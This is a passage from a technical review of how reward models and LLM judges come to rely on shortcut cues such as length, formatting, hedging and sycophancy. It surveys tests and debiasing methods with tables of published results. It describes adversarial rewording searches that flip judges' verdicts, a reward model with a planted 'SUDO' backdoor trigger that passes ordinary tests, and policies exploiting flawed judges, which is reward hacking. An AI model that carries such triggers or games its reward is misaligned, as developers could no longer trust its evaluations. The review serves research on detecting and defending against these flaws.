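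The developer tests the judge on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses. Training then starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and raises the judge's score while penalising drift from that policy. The ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained with the corrected judge to the one trained with the original, and distinguish four main outcomes:

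| | True quality of responses | Use of other spurious cues |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful correction** | Rises | Unchanged |
| **Contaminated success** | Rises | Changes |
| **Bias substitution** | Stays the same or falls | Changes |
| **Overcorrection** | Falls | Unchanged |

They prove that a developer cannot use the audit set to distinguish these outcomes. They construct four cases with the same judge, correction, audit set, penalty and measure of true quality, but different reference policies. Each case ends in a different outcome. Because only the reference policy differs, any score computed from the audit set is the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

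The outcome of training depends on the reference policy. Suppose a judge gives 1 point to careful, correct answers, 0 to vague, wrong ones and 2 to confident, wrong ones. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the reference policy's probabilities for these answers by 2.72, 1 and 7.39, respectively, then rescales them to add up to 100%.

| | Careful and correct | Vague and wrong | Confident and wrong |
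|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A, before training** | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| **Policy A, after training** | 70.3% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| **Policy B, before training** | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| **Policy B, after training** | 36.7% | 13.5% | 49.8% |

The judge has the same fault in both cases and would get the same score on any fixed set of responses. But training improves policy A, which rarely writes confident, wrong answers, and makes policy B worse.

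Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a judge's scores. Doubling every score leaves the judge's preferences unchanged, but it affects training as much as halving $\beta$ does.

The theorem shows that these four cases can exist, not that they are common. Its proof uses a simplified mathematical setting and reference policies chosen to produce the four outcomes. It shows that even complete knowledge of how a judge scores a fixed set of responses may not reveal how training with that judge will turn out. It does not directly address how to distinguish a shortcut judge from a sound one, because the judge is the same in all four cases.

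According to a second theorem, the missing evidence is responses from the policies that training produces. The developer has to measure how much their true quality and their use of every other spurious cue changed, and can then place the result in the first table. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two reference policies, while tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. In their own experiment, a length penalty shortened a policy's responses but made it overconfident. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

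Gathering this evidence takes a lot of work when people have to assess the new responses, and it covers only the cues that someone thought to measure. It takes much less work when there is an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) checked a judge against the key on all 25,600 responses that a policy wrote during a training run. The judge's probabilities differed from the policy's true accuracy by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for another judge built on the same model. The first judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so the paper reports no sign that the policy was exploiting it.

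### How well accuracy predicts the results of training

If accuracy misses important differences between judges, some equally accurate judges should train policies of very different quality. Lai and colleagues found two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The table gives each judge's percentage accuracy and, in brackets, the percentage of its correct verdicts whose reasons missed the point of a reference explanation.

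| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | 74.1 (40.0) | 87.9 (20.1) | 65.2 (36.9) |
| **RRM-32B** | 74.7 (59.0) | 88.5 (36.7) | 65.1 (62.4) |

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B is the larger judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, where training with it had steadily improved another policy's scores on science questions. That paper's training setup differed from Lai and colleagues' in several ways, but the contrast fits the point that a judge's usefulness depends on more than the judge itself.

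Lai and colleagues then compared seven judges. They correlated the policies' average performance with the judges' accuracy, and with a combined score that counts a verdict only if both the verdict and its reasons are right. RRM-32B strongly affects the result, so the table also gives the correlations without it, recalculated from the published scores.

| | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Combined score, all seven | Combined score, without RRM-32B |
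|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HelpSteer3** | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| **RewardBench 2** | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| **PPE-Preference** | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, accuracy is a fairly good predictor, though still worse than the combined score. The case for checking reasons therefore depends partly on one judge's failure, though it is the kind a developer would most want to foresee. Seven judges, or six without RRM-32B, are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and those six all come from two Qwen models.

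Larger differences in accuracy can matter a great deal. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on an Android phone, using four sources of reward to decide whether it had succeeded.

| | Accuracy of the reward | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based checker** | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
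| **GPT-5.2** | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| **Qwen** | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The trained models' results closely follow their judges' accuracy, except that the model trained with GPT-5.2 as judge did slightly better than the one trained with the equally accurate Qwen judge. When GPT-5.2 accepted an attempt, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen, so it rewarded fewer failures. The researchers consider this only suggestive, because the two trained models tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The table uses each model's best checkpoint.

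*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that accuracy was among the best predictors of a trained policy's performance, and its evaluations had a correlation of 0.77 with that performance. Lai and colleagues point out that this work trained policies by DPO on fixed data, so the policies could not write new kinds of responses and learn from the judge's mistakes about them.

The training method may therefore explain some of the disagreement. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate judges generally produced better policies, but that policy quality varied considerably among judges with similar accuracy. Accuracy predicted policy quality better for best-of-N selection than for PPO, probably because best-of-N only chooses among responses the policy already writes, while PPO can train the policy to write responses unlike any in the test set.

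How well a judge works in PPO also depends on whether it matches the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that some judges did worse in PPO, despite scoring well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection, when they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. When the judge and policy did match, more accuracy brought little benefit. Four such judges scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but their PPO policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

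Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and others help. The paper introduces versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted policy performance better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Accuracy also does not show how often a judge gives every response in a GRPO group the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures these ties separately.

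### What accuracy can rule out

High accuracy can still rule out reliance on a particular cue. A judge that only compares lengths cannot match more labels than length does. If length matches a share $w$ of the labels and a judge's accuracy $A$ is higher than that, then its accuracy on pairs won by the shorter response must satisfy

$$a_S \ge \frac{A - w}{1 - w}$$

If the longer response won 80% of the pairs, a judge with 95% accuracy must be right on at least 75% of the pairs that the shorter response won. On a benchmark where the longer response won half the pairs, a judge with 90% accuracy must be right on at least 80% of the pairs that the shorter response won. Such accuracy rules out length as the judge's only method, but the judge could still be using a combination of cues that together match more labels than length does.

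Accuracy on a well-chosen subgroup is more informative than overall accuracy because it measures $a_S$ directly. *RM-Bench* (2024) trained policies by PPO with different judges, keeping the data and settings the same. It then compared the policies with their judges' accuracy on hard pairs, in which the worse response has the fancier style. Policies whose judges did better on these pairs lost less performance when the evaluation controlled for style.

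## Tests that separate a shortcut judge from a sound one

To find out how a judge reaches its verdicts, a developer has to test it on cases where a shortcut and sound assessment lead to different verdicts. Preference data already contain some of these cases. A developer can also create them by editing responses, look for them in other datasets, or search for cues that nobody suspected.

### Conflict pairs

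The set of 1,000 includes 320 conflict pairs, in which the better response is the shorter one. On these pairs, a judge that assesses the responses always picks the better one, and a judge that compares lengths always picks the longer one. Each judge matches the original labels on 160 of these pairs, so counting matches would not separate them. Someone has to reread the pairs and decide which response is better.

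A real judge will fall somewhere in between. If it picks the longer, worse response on 120 of the 320 pairs (37.5%), it may be using length, or it may be bad at assessing responses. Its error rate on pairs where the better response is also longer helps to tell which. If it errs on 37.5% of those as well, length is probably not affecting its verdicts. If it errs on only 5%, then length, or something that goes with it, probably is.

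RM-Bench varies the style of each response while holding its content constant. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark starts with detailed responses that use headings and bold type, and a language model rewrites each one in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Pairing the three versions of the better response with the three versions of the worse one gives nine comparisons. The better response has the fancier style in three, the worse one does in another three, and the styles match in the rest. A judge that attends only to content should do well on all nine, but the smallest of the new Skywork judges did only slightly better than guessing when the worse response had the fancier style.

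A quicker version of the test skips the rereading and compares a judge's accuracy on pairs where the label favors the longer response with its accuracy on pairs where the label favors the shorter one. This can make a sound judge appear to rely on length. Suppose the better response is longer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators mislabel 20% of the pairs at random. The labels then favor the shorter response in 320 pairs, but 160 of those labels are wrong. A judge that assesses every pair correctly scores 94% where the labels favor the longer response and only 50% where they favor the shorter one.

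Conflict pairs can also be scarce. They made up 0.7% of the original legal comparisons, so a developer would need about 55,000 comparisons to find the 385 conflict pairs that give a margin of error of five points. The developer also has to know which cue to test. *BiasReducer* covers seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. A judge could pass the tests for all seven and still favour the style of a particular model.

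### Controlled edits

In an edit test, the tester changes one property of a response while trying to keep its quality the same, then counts how many verdicts change. Because the two versions differ only in the edit, a changed verdict is better evidence that the property influenced the judge than a verdict on a conflict pair.

Fein and colleagues ran several of these tests on five reward models. The first two columns below show how often each model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one in grade-school math, before and after the correct solution was padded. The third shows how many points of accuracy the model lost, averaged over four datasets, when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The last two show how often the model favored an answer that the user had suggested in the prompt. All columns except the third are percentages.

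| | Correct solution concise | Correct solution padded | Points lost to hedging | Agrees when user is wrong | Agrees when user is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeBERTa (older)** | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| **AllenAI, Llama-8B** | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| **Skywork, Llama-8B** | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| **Skywork, Qwen-8B** | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 95.9 |
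| **Skywork, Qwen-0.6B** | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 84.0 |

An edit can expose a shortcut by raising accuracy as well as by lowering it. DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy on padded solutions would look respectable by itself, but its accuracy was at about chance level when the two solutions had similar lengths.

The hedging result is more worrying than a mild dislike of hesitant answers, because admitting doubt should help an answer that is wrong. The Skywork Llama model preferred the hedged version of a wrong mathematics answer only 0.7% of the time. There were exceptions, such as the AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one set of factual questions.

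The last two columns show why an edit test needs a control. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. The AllenAI model followed nearly every right suggestion and more than half the wrong ones, which looks like deference to the user. DeBERTa followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often, and it changed 40% of its correct answers even when the user agreed with them. Its answers seem to shift with any change to the prompt, so the 63.3% rate at which it followed wrong suggestions is poor evidence of sycophancy.

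Results from one dataset may not be representative either. When Fein and colleagues reordered the possible answers in the prompt, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the difference was zero.

They also tested the cause from inside the reward models. They averaged a model's internal representations of padded solutions and of concise ones, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from each representation $h$ before the model computed its score:

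$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on concise ones. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its success on padded solutions had depended on this direction. The method did little for the Skywork Llama model. It failed for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other harm.

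### Searching for an edit that works

Fein and colleagues chose their edits in advance, whereas *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a search for edits that reverse a correct verdict. It calls a judge unstable on a pair if some edit reverses the judge's preference but not people's.

In one version of the search, the researchers calculated which five words or word fragments in each response most affected the judge's scores, and had GPT-4o reword those places without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping when the verdict flipped. In another version, they added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, trying five pairs of phrases in turn. On harmlessness comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset, rewording reversed 41.0% of the correct verdicts of a Skywork Llama judge, and the added phrases reversed 36.0%. For Beaver-7B, a judge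 trained for safety, rewording reversed 53.2% and the added phrases 76.0%.

These rates count pairs on which at least one attempt succeeded, so they don't show how often ordinary differences in wording change a verdict. If a single rewording had a 5% chance of reversing a verdict, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once on 54% of pairs. According to the paper, its phrase test is meant only to show that instability exists. The rates are still relevant to training, because training a policy is also a search for whatever raises its score.

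The reversal rate also depends on the starting pairs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the added phrases reversed 85.0% of the Skywork Llama judge's correct verdicts. But without the phrases, the judge had ranked only 28.4% of the pairs correctly, far below chance. That suggests something odd about the pairs or their labels, and the 85.0% covers only an unusual minority of verdicts.

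### When an edit changes more than it should

Both kinds of edit test work only if the edit doesn't change the answer's quality, which is hard to ensure. A reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with a warning that it may be misleading. In one published rewording, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to relax begins with "Wow", which could well make it worse.

Language models asked to edit one attribute of a response also change other things. *RATE* (2024) shows this by having a model alter one attribute and then change it back. The rewards did not return to their original distribution, as they would have if the model had altered nothing else. The paper therefore compares responses rewritten once with responses rewritten twice, so that both sets contain the model's unintended changes.

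A second edit can help separate wording from content. *Not X, but When* (2026) tested whether judges favour sentences of the form "not X, but Y", which many chatbots often use. It compared each original with "Y, not X", which keeps the content, and with Y alone, which drops the rejected alternative. Three of the evaluators repeatedly preferred the original form, even where the correction was optional.

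Some cues are hard to edit, such as a model's style, which runs through a whole response. Fein and colleagues instead measured whether rewards varied with how typical a response was of one language model compared with others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. They could reflect higher rewards for a familiar style or real differences in quality.

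A judge that rarely reverses its verdicts isn't necessarily sound, since a judge that ignores length may ignore errors too. The developer also needs to test edits that should reverse the verdict, such as replacing a true claim with a false one while keeping the length and tone the same.

### Transfer to other sources

A developer can test for shortcuts without choosing a cue by running the judge on pairs from a source not used in its training, such as another dataset, another group of annotators, or responses from other language models. A shortcut that depends on how one dataset was made should stop working on these pairs.

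Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained three reward models to compare answers to questions about images. They trained each model on a different dataset and tested it on all three datasets. GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback, people corrected models' answers to make RLHF-V, and the makers of POVID inserted false details into correct answers. The figures are percentages.

| | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
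|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on VLFeedback** | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| **Trained on POVID** | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| **Trained on RLHF-V** | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The judges averaged 91.4% on held-out pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. The POVID judge went from a perfect score to slightly worse than guessing.

The likely reason is that the judges barely needed the images. When Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing, which is the same idea as testing a judge without the prompt, accuracy on the judges' own datasets fell by an average of only 1.2 points. In POVID, the inserted details often had nothing to do with the question, so a judge could use them to spot the rejected answer. Judges trained only on text stayed accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the answers' lengths, so length was not the main cue. The amount of training data also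 mattered little. A judge trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, against 79.3% for one trained on all 79,000.

To connect the drop to text-only cues, they defined a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation. It takes three steps:

1. Train a second judge, $M_t$, from the same starting model and the same pairs, but without the images.
2. Run $M_t$ on another dataset and divide the pairs into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
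3. Compare the accuracy of the standard judge, $M$, on the two groups:

$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(M \mid M_t \text{ right}) - \text{Acc}(M \mid M_t \text{ wrong})$$

A judge that relies on the same textual cues as $M_t$ should do badly where those cues fail. The measure of this effect averaged 39.5 points across the six combinations of training and test sets, ranging from 14.2 to 57.5. So even with the images, the standard judges tended to fail on the same pairs as the judges without them.

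Part of this would happen without any shortcut, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose both judges are right on 95% of the easy half of a dataset and 55% of the hard half, and that within each half their mistakes are independent. The standard judge then scores 80% on the pairs that $M_t$ gets right and 59% on the rest. This degradation of 21 points is well below the average Li and colleagues found but above their lowest value. A useful control would be to train a judge on the test dataset itself and score it on the same two groups. If it also does much worse on the second group, those pairs are probably just hard.

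A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new labels measure something else. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on preferences about creative and other subjective writing in English and Chinese. Scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while generative ones did considerably better. A scalar model that is good at checking facts and whether instructions were followed could still fail on these pairs, because the preferences depend on taste.

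Testing on a second dataset can also miss a shortcut. If the longer response wins 80% of the pairs in both datasets, a judge that compares lengths scores 80% on both. The developer therefore has to pick sources that differ in the cue, which is easier if the data is grouped by how it was produced. For example, the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on PRISM seemed to detect which language model had written a response. Training a reward model without one language model's responses, then testing it on them, would show how much its accuracy depends on having trained on that language model's responses.

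### Searching for unknown cues

UNMASK, the method by Ravuru and Srivastava, looks for cues that nobody has named in advance:

1. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that tests for it.
2. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and the first repairs any code that doesn't. The method then merges near-duplicates.
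3. The code runs on every example. A pattern survives if it predicts a label in 70% of the data, after a correction for the number of patterns tried, and does so again in the other 30%.
4. The method then turns to a trained classifier and looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. If the classifier gives that label more often there than when the pattern is absent, it may be using the pattern.
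5. A language model edits the pattern out while keeping the meaning, and the method measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first three steps on RewardBench 2. In the benchmark's Focus section, 82% of responses longer than 300 words were rejected, against about 42% of shorter responses, an odds ratio of 6.39. The raters evidently did not favour length there, so a judge that had learned to prefer length elsewhere would lose accuracy on these pairs.

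Other sections had different cues. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 in favour of the chosen response. Headings were associated with the chosen response in the factuality section, and an apology had an odds ratio of 25.5 on safety prompts. The search also found the names of the Harry Potter houses, with an odds ratio of 3.6, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to noise tied to that topic.

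None of this shows that any judge uses these cues, because no judge was tested, and a model may not use every pattern in the data. In the language-inference experiments, the search found ten patterns, but the last two steps found that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, relied on only six.

The search relies on lines of code, which can count words or headings but cannot easily recognise a condescending tone. The editing step often removes several patterns at once, so it may exaggerate the effect of each. A reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

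*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases in a judge's behaviour instead of in the dataset. It generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, filtered them using edited responses, and arrived at six candidate biases. These are more specific than "length" or "confidence". But a cue that appears in 2% of pairs would be missing from a random sample of 50 about 36% of the time.

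### From a known shortcut to none

Controlled edits give the best evidence that a judge uses a known shortcut, if the edits are clean. Conflict pairs are weaker evidence of a cause, but they show how often the shortcut determines the judge's choice between real responses. Transfer tests can reveal that a judge depends on an unknown feature of its training data, but the developer first has to rule out harder pairs and different standards as explanations. The developer can then search for candidate features to test with new edits.

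Showing that a judge uses no shortcut is much harder, because the developer has to rule out every possible cue. If 300 edits for length reverse no verdicts, the developer can be about 95% confident that such edits reverse fewer than 1% of verdicts on similar pairs. This doesn't show whether the judge relies on formatting, or on length in another kind of conversation.

A negative result may also come from a weak test. The word pattern that neither BERT nor RoBERTa seemed to use had only 27 usable edits. With so few, the test for BERT had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. When no pattern survived in RewardBench 2's section on precise instructions, Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the section had no surface cues or only cues that their code could not express.

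The judge with the planted "SUDO" trigger, from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, shows that good test results can be badly misleading. It was right on 73.9% of ordinary harmlessness pairs, the highest of the four judges in the study. Rewording reversed 30.7% of its correct verdicts and added phrases reversed 26.6%, both the lowest rates of the four. A developer choosing by those three results would have picked this judge, even though adding "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct verdicts.

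Someone planted that cue deliberately, and most shortcuts should be easier to find. But ordinary data can also contain cues that are rare in a test set and common in the responses a policy later learns to write. Asking the judge for its reasons does not reliably reveal these cues, since its stated reasons may not be the ones it used. A more thorough test on the same responses is not enough either, because the outcome of training also depends on the policy. In the earlier example, the same judge improved policy A and made policy B worse.

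## What happens when the reward, the data or the training method is changed

If one part of the training setup makes judges rely on shortcuts, changing only that part should reduce their reliance. Earlier sections described three such changes, one for each explanation, and all of them helped: a reward for good reasons, more carefully checked pairs, and a loss that discourages very large margins. Newer methods change the same parts in other ways, and some of their results give a better idea of which part matters.

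### Rewarding critiques on pairs that have only labels

Few preference pairs come with a written explanation, so a reward based on people's reasons usually covers only a small part of the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues extended such a reward to the rest of the data in *EnGRICH* (October 2026). They trained judges on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had critiques written by annotators and 48,000 had only labels.

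Two helper models score the critiques. One reads a pair and lists the key points that a good critique should cover, which it learned to do from lists that a larger model had extracted from the human critiques. The other compares the judge's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$ points match, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, the critique scores

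$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets three of five points right, omits one and misstates one scores 0.67. If it had omitted the misstated point too, it would have scored 0.75, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and $1 + \lambda q$ for a right one, where $q$ is the critique's score and $\lambda$ is the weight given to it.

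EnGRICH also has the judge try again when every verdict in a GRPO group is wrong. The judge gets one of its failed critiques with the key points and their marks, but not the label. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the failed one, and the group provides a training signal again.

The table gives percentage accuracy for two base models. The average covers seven test sets, including RM-Bench.

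| | Average, Qwen3-4B | Average, Gemma3-12B | RM-Bench, Qwen3-4B | RM-Bench, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 62.9 | 63.1 | 69.9 | 65.8 |
| **Accuracy reward only** | 65.9 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 72.6 |
| **Critique reward of Zongqi Wang and colleagues** | 66.3 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| **EnGRICH** | 69.2 | 70.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |

EnGRICH beat accuracy-only training by about three points on average, but by only one or two on RM-Bench, the test designed to catch stylistic shortcuts. The third row is some evidence against the view that the verdict-only reward is to blame, because the earlier critique reward made almost no difference here, though it had beaten accuracy-only training in its developers' experiments. Li and colleagues may not have tuned a rival method as carefully as their own, but the result suggests that rewarding critiques helps only if the critiques are scored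 well.

Their experiments with parts of the method removed support the same conclusion. When they dropped only the critique score from the Gemma judge's reward, its average fell from 70.3% to 68.2%, and the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. This is close to a test of the reward alone, and the drop in the average equals most of EnGRICH's advantage over accuracy-only training. But when they stopped training the model that lists the key points, the average fell to 66.7%, below accuracy-only training. When they used the critique score and the second chances only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the average was 67.4%, the same as accuracy-only training.

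In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 pairs and labels fixed and varied how many came with human critiques, from none to 12,000. Accuracy and critique quality both rose with the number of critiques. With the pairs and labels fixed, the data view can explain this improvement only if "data" includes people's reasons.

Training with the EnGRICH judge also produced a better policy. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the policy scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the accuracy-only judge and 87.1% after training with the EnGRICH judge.

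The method is vulnerable to biased labels. On pairs without human critiques, the model that lists key points gets a higher reward when its list gives higher scores to critiques that reach the labelled verdict. If annotators wrongly chose the longer response, the model is rewarded for key points that favour that response. Its initial training on human critiques should limit this, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to eliminate reward hacking.

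### Why balancing the data may not be enough

The clearest experiments that change the data add pairs in which neither response is better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, May 2026) introduced this idea. The paper divides a response's features into those that make it better and spurious ones that do not, and studies how a simple model trained by DPO comes to use the spurious ones.

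They find that training can produce reliance on length in two ways. If the chosen responses are longer on average, the first training step raises the weight on length. Even if chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average, the weight on length can rise or fall because length is correlated with a feature that does matter. Adding more pairs from the same source doesn't reduce the reliance, because it changes neither the average difference in length nor the correlation.

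The correlation causes trouble for developers who simply balance the lengths. Take the earlier set in which the better response is longer in 800 of 1,000 pairs and 200 labelling mistakes fall at random. The longer response wins 680 pairs, but a judge that assesses perfectly has no use for length. Now suppose a developer discards pairs that the longer response won, at random, until only 320 of them remain to match the 320 that the shorter one won. This multiplies the odds in favour of the longer response by 320/680. The Bradley-Terry judge with the lowest loss still gives 1.39 points for being better, but it now also takes off

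$$\ln\frac{680}{320} \approx 0.75$$

points for being longer. The balanced data have created a bias against length where there was none. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average difference in style between chosen and rejected responses, concedes that this does not remove the effect of the correlation.

### How ties discourage a shortcut

Moya and colleagues use "tie" to mean a pair of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. They pick the winner of each tie at random and add the ties to the ordinary pairs, without changing the loss.

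Suppose a long response and a short one tie because they are equally good. A judge that gives the longer response an 80% chance of winning has an average loss of 0.92 on such ties, while a judge that gives each response an even chance has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. Ties therefore push the weight on length toward zero. They don't directly affect the weight on quality, because the responses do not differ in quality.

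In the original set of 1,000 pairs, where annotators' mistakes favoured the longer response, the judge with the lowest loss gave 1.39 points each for quality and length. Adding 250 ties lowers the weight on length to 0.93, and adding 1,000 lowers it to 0.49, while the weight on quality falls only to 1.27. With these ties added, the judge picks the better response on conflict pairs. Its accuracy on the original labels stays at 80%, so a developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would miss this improvement.

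Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a language model to recommend hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age and lobby size only correlated with quality in the training data. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

| | Same correlations as in training | Correlations suppressed | Correlations reversed |
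|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pairs only** | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| **With ties** | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

This is strong evidence that the data can cause the problem and that different data can largely fix it, at least in an artificial task. The fix does not carry over directly to a generative judge with an accuracy reward. Ties work through the Bradley-Terry or DPO loss, which penalises unwarranted confidence. Under an accuracy reward, a judge that always picks the longer response earns 0.5 on ties on average, the same as any other judge, because the winner of each tie is random. Training on ties therefore does not, on average, push the judge away from using length. To make ties useful for a generative judge, a developer would probably have to allow a verdict of "equal" and reward it.

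Ties also require some way of knowing that two responses are equally good. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, one commenter agrees that if developers can only measure how good a response looks after careful inspection, ties cannot take the model beyond that measure. The commenter says that ties would still make the model rely less on how good a response looks at a glance.

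### Choosing which ties to add

In October, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked whether a few well-chosen ties could do most of the work. They made each tie from an ordinary pair, by taking the chosen response and applying an edit that changes its spurious features but not its quality. If $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers one version to the other, and $d$ is the difference in their spurious features, the tie's pull on the model is proportional to

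$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent on it. If two ties have the same difference in features, one with a margin of 2 produces a gradient about 7.6 times as large as one with a margin of 0.2. The researchers therefore tried picking the ties with the largest margins. They also tried a method that needs more computation, which estimates how much each tie would reduce the use of spurious features.

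A small Llama model was fine-tuned on the hotel task and on a safety task in which the safer response usually contained more emojis. The correlations were reversed at test time. With 500 ties chosen by margin, accuracy was 92.1% on the hotel task and 68.4% on the safety task, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 chosen at random. Both sets had the same number of ties, so extra training data cannot explain the difference. In a separate test on artificial numerical data, a small reward model also gained about 7.5 points from 500 ties chosen by margin.

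On ordinary preference data, picking ties by margin could select pairs that aren't ties. In these tasks, the researchers knew exactly which features mattered, so they could make edits that left those features unchanged. With real text, an edit meant to remove padding will sometimes remove something useful, and a good judge will then strongly prefer the original. That pair isn't a tie, but its large margin would make it one of the first picked. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

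### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

DynaCF, which Liu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, keeps the pairs and labels and changes how much each pair counts. Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of each chosen response, with different formatting, wording or tone but the same main content. During training, the method repeatedly checks how much these edits change the current reward model's margin and whether they reverse its preference. Each pair then gets a weight of

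$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $s$ is the average change in margin plus a penalty for reversals. If two edits change the margin by 0.5 and 0.3 and neither reverses the preference, the pair counts for 60% of its usual weight. A pair whose chosen response wins mainly on its formatting loses most of its influence, while a pair with a plain chosen response tends to keep it.

Liu and colleagues trained scalar reward models on HelpSteer3 with and without these weights. On the RM-Bench pairs where the worse response has the fancier style, the weights raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an eight-billion-parameter one. The smaller model went from being misled by style to performing at chance, so it still could not judge these pairs reliably. Accuracy on the easy pairs hardly changed.

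The timing of the weights also mattered. When Liu and colleagues computed them once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below the ordinary method. Weights computed once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and weights updated throughout training gave the full benefit. This could mean that the learning algorithm is the cause, since the same pair is harmful at one stage and not at another. It could also happen if a fixed set of bad pairs caused the whole problem, because a reward model that has barely trained has nearly meaningless margins and so produces poor weights. A fairer test would compute the weights from a fully trained reward model and then train a new one with those weights held fixed.

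Liu and colleagues also measured reliance on surface features directly and found that edits changed the DynaCF model's margins and preferences less. But the method can only protect against cues that its rules cover, and it edits only the chosen responses.

### Penalising the link between reward and cue

PRISM, the training method of Ye and colleagues from October 2025 (unrelated to the PRISM dataset), changes the loss. It requires a numerical score for each suspected shortcut. Simple code measures features such as length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates others, such as sycophancy. The loss is then

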